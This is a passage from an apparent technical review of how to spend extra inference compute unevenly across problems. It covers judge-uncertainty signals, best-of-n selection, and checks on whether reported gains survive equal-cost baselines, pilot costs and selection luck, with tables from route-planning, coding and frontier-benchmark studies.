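Selecting by margin, the gap between the top two scores, was barely better than selecting at random. Across all 5,000 prompts, the margin rule reached an average quality of 0.796, compared with 0.795 for random selection and 0.834 for the best possible selection.

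#### Why close scores are a poor signal

The expected benefit of correcting a choice is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the quality lost if it is. A wider margin made the judge slightly more likely to be right. But when the judge was wrong despite a wide margin, the loss was often larger, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The judge also used only about 20 different scores. In the 500-prompt sample, answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts, making the margin zero.

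Asking the judge for a 95% interval around each score gave a better signal. The intervals were too narrow, containing the right value only 74% of the time, but prompts with wide intervals had more wrong choices and larger losses. In a separate test on 150 prompts, interval width captured 25% of the possible gain, so the result held beyond the prompts Landesberg first examined. But on a set of math problems, the correlation between interval width and the benefit of a correction was 0.13, half the value on chat.

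The standard deviation of five repeated scores predicted the benefit about as well as interval width did. When Landesberg sorted prompts into five groups by standard deviation, the judge tended to make slightly fewer wrong choices in the groups with more variable scores, but those wrong choices lost much more quality.

Prompts on which all the answers got low scores also tended to benefit more from a correction, so giving harder prompts more checking was better than choosing prompts at random. But a rule that combined the average score with the margin captured only 18% of the possible gain with corrections on a quarter of the 5,000 prompts.

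#### Repeating only the leading scores

Landesberg also ran a simulation with actual repeated judge calls on the 500 prompts. With one call per answer, the judge chose the best answer 48.4% of the time. Averaging five calls on every answer raised this to 51.4%. An adaptive version rescored only the top two answers, stopping when the gap between their scores was wide enough or each had three scores. It reached 51.0%, achieving 87% of the improvement with 23% of the extra calls.

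This saving came mainly from ignoring the two lower-ranked answers, not from identifying difficult prompts. Each prompt could get at most eight calls, four initial ones plus two more on each of the two leading answers. The average was 7.7, so almost every prompt got nearly the maximum. The total improvement was also small, at 2.6 points on 500 prompts, or 13 better choices.

### New evidence or a repeated opinion

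Extra compute helps more with hard judgements when it reveals something the first check missed. Suppose two programs work on ordinary lists but give different results for an empty one. If a judge misses that case the first time, calling it again is likely to miss it too. Running both programs on an empty list exposes the difference, and the judge then only has to decide which output is correct.

The Terminal-Bench comparison is consistent with this, since the verifier that only scored the record of each run chose correctly on slightly fewer tasks than the one that also inspected files and ran checks.

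Letting a verifier run code doesn't always help most on the hardest problems. Zhong and colleagues' *Solve-Detect-Verify* includes ProcessBench results for GenPRM, a 32-billion-parameter verifier, with eight votes per solution. Running code raised its score by 6.3 points on grade-school math, 1.2 on MATH, 0.2 on OlympiadBench and 5.2 on Omni-MATH. Code can confirm a calculation but may not help much in finding a missing case in an argument.

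A judge can also get more information from the same answers by comparing them directly instead of scoring each one separately. Landesberg examined 3,662 pairs of answers that GPT-5 had scored equally even though their reference scores differed. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for breaking the ties at random. It was right on 66.3% of the pairs with the smallest differences in quality and 94.1% of those with the largest, so direct comparison helped least on the closest pairs.

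Comparing answers directly worked less well than scoring them individually when choosing among four answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, scoring each answer once captured 26.2% of the possible improvement over random choice on 100 prompts. Comparing all six pairs captured 12.3% and used more than twice as many tokens. In a smaller test with GPT-5, comparisons also did worse, at 68.6% compared with 79.8% for individual scoring.

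For programs, disagreement between outputs is a more useful signal than disagreement between judge calls. If a task has only one correct output for a given input and two programs produce different ones, at least one program is wrong. A developer can use these conflicts to decide where more checking could help, without relying on a judge's confidence. The method misses errors that all the candidates share, and it needs valid inputs on which the programs' outputs differ.

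## Testing whether a reported gain is real

A paper can report a large compute saving from uneven allocation but be a poor guide to what a developer would gain. A few checks catch most of the errors, and they work just as well on a developer's own system.

### A strong baseline at equal cost

If a verifier can confirm success, the baseline should be round-robin allocation, because uniform allocation is too easy to beat. The adaptive method and the baseline should use the same total compute, including judge calls. Bae cites an audit of video models in which no adaptive method beat uniform compute once verification counted toward the budget.

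A second baseline should use whatever information is available without extra sampling. In Bae's route-planning tests, a simple rule gave unfamiliar maps 20 times as many samples as familiar ones. It closed 9.0% of the gap to the reference tours for one neural network and 8.2% for another. A rule that estimated each map's needs from trial samples closed 10.1% and 10.4%, so most of its gain could be had by knowing only whether a map was familiar. The simple rule was also risky, because it widened the gap by 11.9% for a third network, which performed well on the unfamiliar maps.

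The comparison should cover the whole system. When Bae improved each selected tour with a local search, reallocating the budget gave slightly worse tours than dividing it uniformly. For the first network, the average tour was 2.8% longer than the reference with reallocation and 2.5% longer without it.

### The cost of estimating difficulty

*Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (Bae, 2026) initially measured these route-planning gains at 11.5% and 12.0% for the two networks that did poorly on unfamiliar maps. Those figures did not count the 500 samples per map used to decide how to divide a budget that averaged 100 samples per map. When the method instead used 20 trial samples per map and counted them against the budget, the gains fell to 3.4% and 4.6%.

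Most of the gain can remain even after counting the compute spent on trials. In the later paper, Bae fitted a curve to each map's 20 trial results, spent half of the remaining budget and then fitted the curves again. This closed 14.4% and 14.5% of the gap, around 90% of what would have been possible with perfect knowledge on those maps.

Finding the problems that need more samples can also take more compute than it saves. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) studies how to measure a model's benchmark score precisely by sampling repeated answers. On 58 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the model was either right at least 98% of the time or wrong at least 98% of the time, so repeating those questions added little information. The best allocation put 90% of the answers on 23 questions. But at one level of precision, the pilot needed to find those questions would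 have used 179,200 answers, more than twice as many as an audit that asked every question in each round.

### Correctness instead of reward

A higher reward-model score doesn't guarantee a better answer, so the final grade should come from an answer key, a fuller test suite or a grader that wasn't used to select the answers.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge picked the best of several answers to open-ended questions, and a separate, larger model graded its choice. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. The separate grades are better evidence than the judge's own scores, but the grader and one of the two judges were both gpt-oss models and may have shared some preferences. Human grades for a sample of the answers would help rule that out.

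### New samples for scoring the allocation

Using the same samples to pick promising problems and to score the result counts lucky successes twice. Suppose 100 problems each have a pass rate of 20% and the budget is 100 attempts. No fixed allocation beats one attempt per problem, which solves 20 on average.

A researcher who doesn't know this has five stored attempts at each problem. By chance, some problems look easier than others. The researcher applies the greedy rule to the apparent pass rates, then uses the same stored attempts to calculate how many problems this would solve:

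| Successes in five stored attempts | Problems | Attempts assigned | Expected solves, stored attempts | Expected solves, new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 41 | 49 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 14.0 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | **29.1** | **18.7** |

The researcher would report a gain of about 45% over uniform allocation. On new attempts, the same plan solves fewer problems than uniform allocation because it abandons 33 problems that were no harder than the rest.

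*Expanding LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured a similar effect in language models when comparing points from which to continue a chain of reasoning. When the same eight continuations were used to choose the best point and to score it, the gain was 14.25 percentage points. When the point was chosen using earlier samples and scored on eight unseen continuations, the gain was 2.01 points. The two procedures could select different points, so luck may not explain the whole difference.

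If the researcher has also tuned the rule's settings, the test needs new problems as well as new samples, because the settings may suit the problems used to choose them. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) compares ways of having one model review another's answers. In that study, two procedures met the same standard on the questions used for selection, but their accuracy on new questions differed by 2.5 points.

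#### An audit that overcorrected

In August 2026, Bae tested for selection luck in route planning on familiar maps. When Bae chose and scored the allocation on the same stored tours, the three networks showed gains of 2.2% to 2.6%. The same procedure produced apparent gains of 1.8% to 3.6% on artificial data where reallocation could not help. Collecting more tours or maps didn't reduce these false gains over the ranges Bae tested.

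Bae then chose the allocation with half of each map's tours and scored it with the other half. The gains became indistinguishable from zero, and Bae concluded that they didn't exist. A correction in November withdrew that conclusion. In this test, each network produces a fixed set of 800 tours per map, so the true gain can be calculated exactly:

| Method | POMO | Attention Model | Sym-NCO |
|---|---|---|---|
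| Same tours choose and score | 2.23% | 2.57% | 2.21% |
| Half choose, half score | 0.49% | 0.17% | 0.22% |
| Exact calculation | 1.57% | 1.12% | 1.19% |

The first method's result was too high because it estimated the value of more samples by averaging 200 random orderings of the tours, which left some noise. The greedy rule then favoured maps where that noise made extra samples look valuable. The second method's result was too low because half of the tours represented the full set poorly. The exact calculation accounts for every possible ordering, much like Brown and colleagues' formula for coverage.

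The correction also changed a result from Bae's second audit, *Spread and Scale*, published in September. That audit included a pre-registered test of whether the spread of difficulty predicts the gain when maps vary in size. The test failed for the Attention Model, with a correlation of 0.16. With exact calculations, the correlation is 0.43 and the test passes. Bae still records the official result as a failure because the method changed afterwards.

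Exact calculation doesn't remove all the luck when the stored samples are a random draw. In Bae's simulations, exact calculation overstated the gain by 0.16 points on average, while splitting the samples understated it by 0.47. Bae therefore treats gains below about one point as indistinguishable from zero in this setting. Reporting both estimates helps. For the Attention Model on the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar maps, the two estimates were 14.1% and 13.9%, so selection luck can't explain that gain.

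It isn't clear how common this error is in work on language models. Bae notes that many papers don't state whether they used separate samples, but did not audit any of them.

### Results at each level of difficulty

An average doesn't show whether a rule helps on some problems and wastes compute on others. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) separates questions on which its method quickly reached a confident answer from the rest. Majority voting with up to 64 samples changed accuracy on the confident group by less than 0.2%, but raised it from 49.0% to 54.5% on the others. This supports moving samples away from the confident group. Splitting the other group further would show how many of its samples went to questions the model could never answer.

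Researchers should also sort problems by difficulty using different samples from those they use to measure the gain. In the example with 100 identical problems, 33 had no successes in five attempts. One new attempt at each would solve between six and seven of them on average, which could make it look as if extra compute had solved impossible problems. To avoid this, Bae used the first 200 samples from each map to measure its difficulty and the other 800 to measure the gain.

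### The headroom beside the gain

In Bae's tests on grade-school math with GPT-4o-mini, the calibration rule captured 102% of the headroom, but the headroom was only 0.2 percentage points. (The share can exceed 100% because the "best" allocation capped the attempts per problem.) When the headroom is small, a rule can also lose more than it could gain. On a mixture of maps where perfect allocation would have closed 0.5% of the gap for POMO, Bae's curve-fitting rule widened the gap by 1.35%.

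How large a gain looks also depends on the units. For the Attention Model, the best allocation closed 13% of the gap on mixed maps, which shortened the average tour by 1.8%. On familiar maps it closed 2%, which shortened the average tour by 0.03%.

#### A small gain that holds up

Iyengar's test of sequential allocation on programming-contest problems passes most of these checks. The baseline was a fixed plan already close to the best possible. The test used half the problems for planning and the other half for scoring, and much fuller test suites determined whether accepted programs were correct. Both approaches relied on the same pilot, so leaving out its compute didn't favour either one.

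The table shows the percentage of problems solved at each budget, measured in units of compute per problem. The last column shows the best fixed plan in hindsight.

| Budget | Fixed plan | Stop early, share the savings | Also re-plan after failures | Best fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.90 | 2.98 | 3.16 | 3.22 |
| 16 | 7.14 | 7.16 | 7.82 | 7.32 |
| 64 | 11.04 | 11.68 | 11.61 | 11.85 |
| 256 | 15.31 | 16.03 | 16.03 | 16.47 |

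Re-planning beat the fixed plan by an average of 0.56 points (95% interval 0.30 to 0.80) and did better in 33 of the 40 combinations of budget and random split. But it beat stopping early and sharing the saved compute by only 0.19 points, which was not statistically significant. A developer who prefers to save compute could stop at the first accepted program and leave the rest unused, which took 5% to 25% less of the budget for about the same success. These results come from simulations based on measured pass rates and error rates, so they don't include any practical problems of running the method live.

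### How many papers favour the hardest problems

At least 13 of the 221 papers in Bae's survey give the hardest inputs the most attempts, without reducing attempts on hopeless ones. Of the confirmed cases, 12 do this at inference and one does it during training. One rule, for example, keeps sampling until an answer reaches a confidence threshold, so the least certain questions use the most samples.

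The 13 papers are 5.9% of the 221, but most of the 221 can't show this pattern because they allocate something other than repeated attempts, such as reasoning length. By Bae's unverified first count, 98 papers do allocate repeated attempts, of which 32 favour harder problems, 14 follow a more complicated pattern and 52 don't state which problems get more.

A keyword search and a search for papers citing ten earlier works together gave 3,016 records. Automated filtering and screening reduced these to 221, but nobody independently checked the screening, so it may have missed relevant papers. In the first round of classification, language models flagged 33 papers, and an automated reading of the full texts left 19. Finally, a language model proposed a verdict on each paper and Bae reviewed it, leaving 13 confirmed cases and 4 borderline ones.

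A second coder, who did not know the first results, reclassified 50 of the papers. The two coders agreed on 41, but much of that agreement could be chance because most papers don't fit the definition. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Bae therefore treats 13 as an approximate lower bound. The survey is good evidence that the rule recurs, but it doesn't measure precisely how often.

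### How far the evidence reaches

Much of the evidence on allocation comes from replaying stored answers, mostly from models released between 2023 and 2025. Replays compare allocation rules fairly because every rule gets the same attempts, but they can't test an agent that learns from a failed attempt and changes its approach.

Newer models solve more problems, but problems still differ in difficulty. Iyengar examined 175 coding systems submitted to SWE-Bench Verified. Of the benchmark's 500 issues, 26 were not resolved by any system, and 67 were resolved by fewer than 5% of the systems.

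In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. They measured the gain from larger token budgets, then compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total number of tokens. A task counted as solved if any run produced a correct answer.

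| Benchmark | Usual and tested budget, tokens | Gain from larger budget, points | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M, 10M | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5M | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M, 10M | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M, 30M | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 16,000, 10M | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

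The gains from larger budgets are hard to compare because the FrontierMath budget grew tenfold, while the SWE-Bench Pro budget didn't quite double. The clearest example of a small gain is HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, where using more than 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. But starting again helped a great deal on HealthBench, so a developer who tested only longer runs would have wrongly concluded that extra compute was useless there.

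The ten-run results measure coverage, so a real system would need a perfect verifier to match them. Unit tests may be close to perfect verifiers for software. Medical advice has no such check, so much of the 28-point difference could disappear when a judge has to choose the answer.

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten shorter runs than with one long one, though the test had only 12 problems. Short runs can end before the model has made enough progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. The formulas for allocating attempts assume that each attempt has a fixed pass rate, so developers working with agents must first decide how long an attempt should be.

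McFadyen and colleagues gave every task in a benchmark the same budget, so they didn't test allocation by difficulty. Bae proposes testing it directly by running a frontier reasoning model on a benchmark that the model's developer uses regularly, with the previous release's results guiding the allocation.
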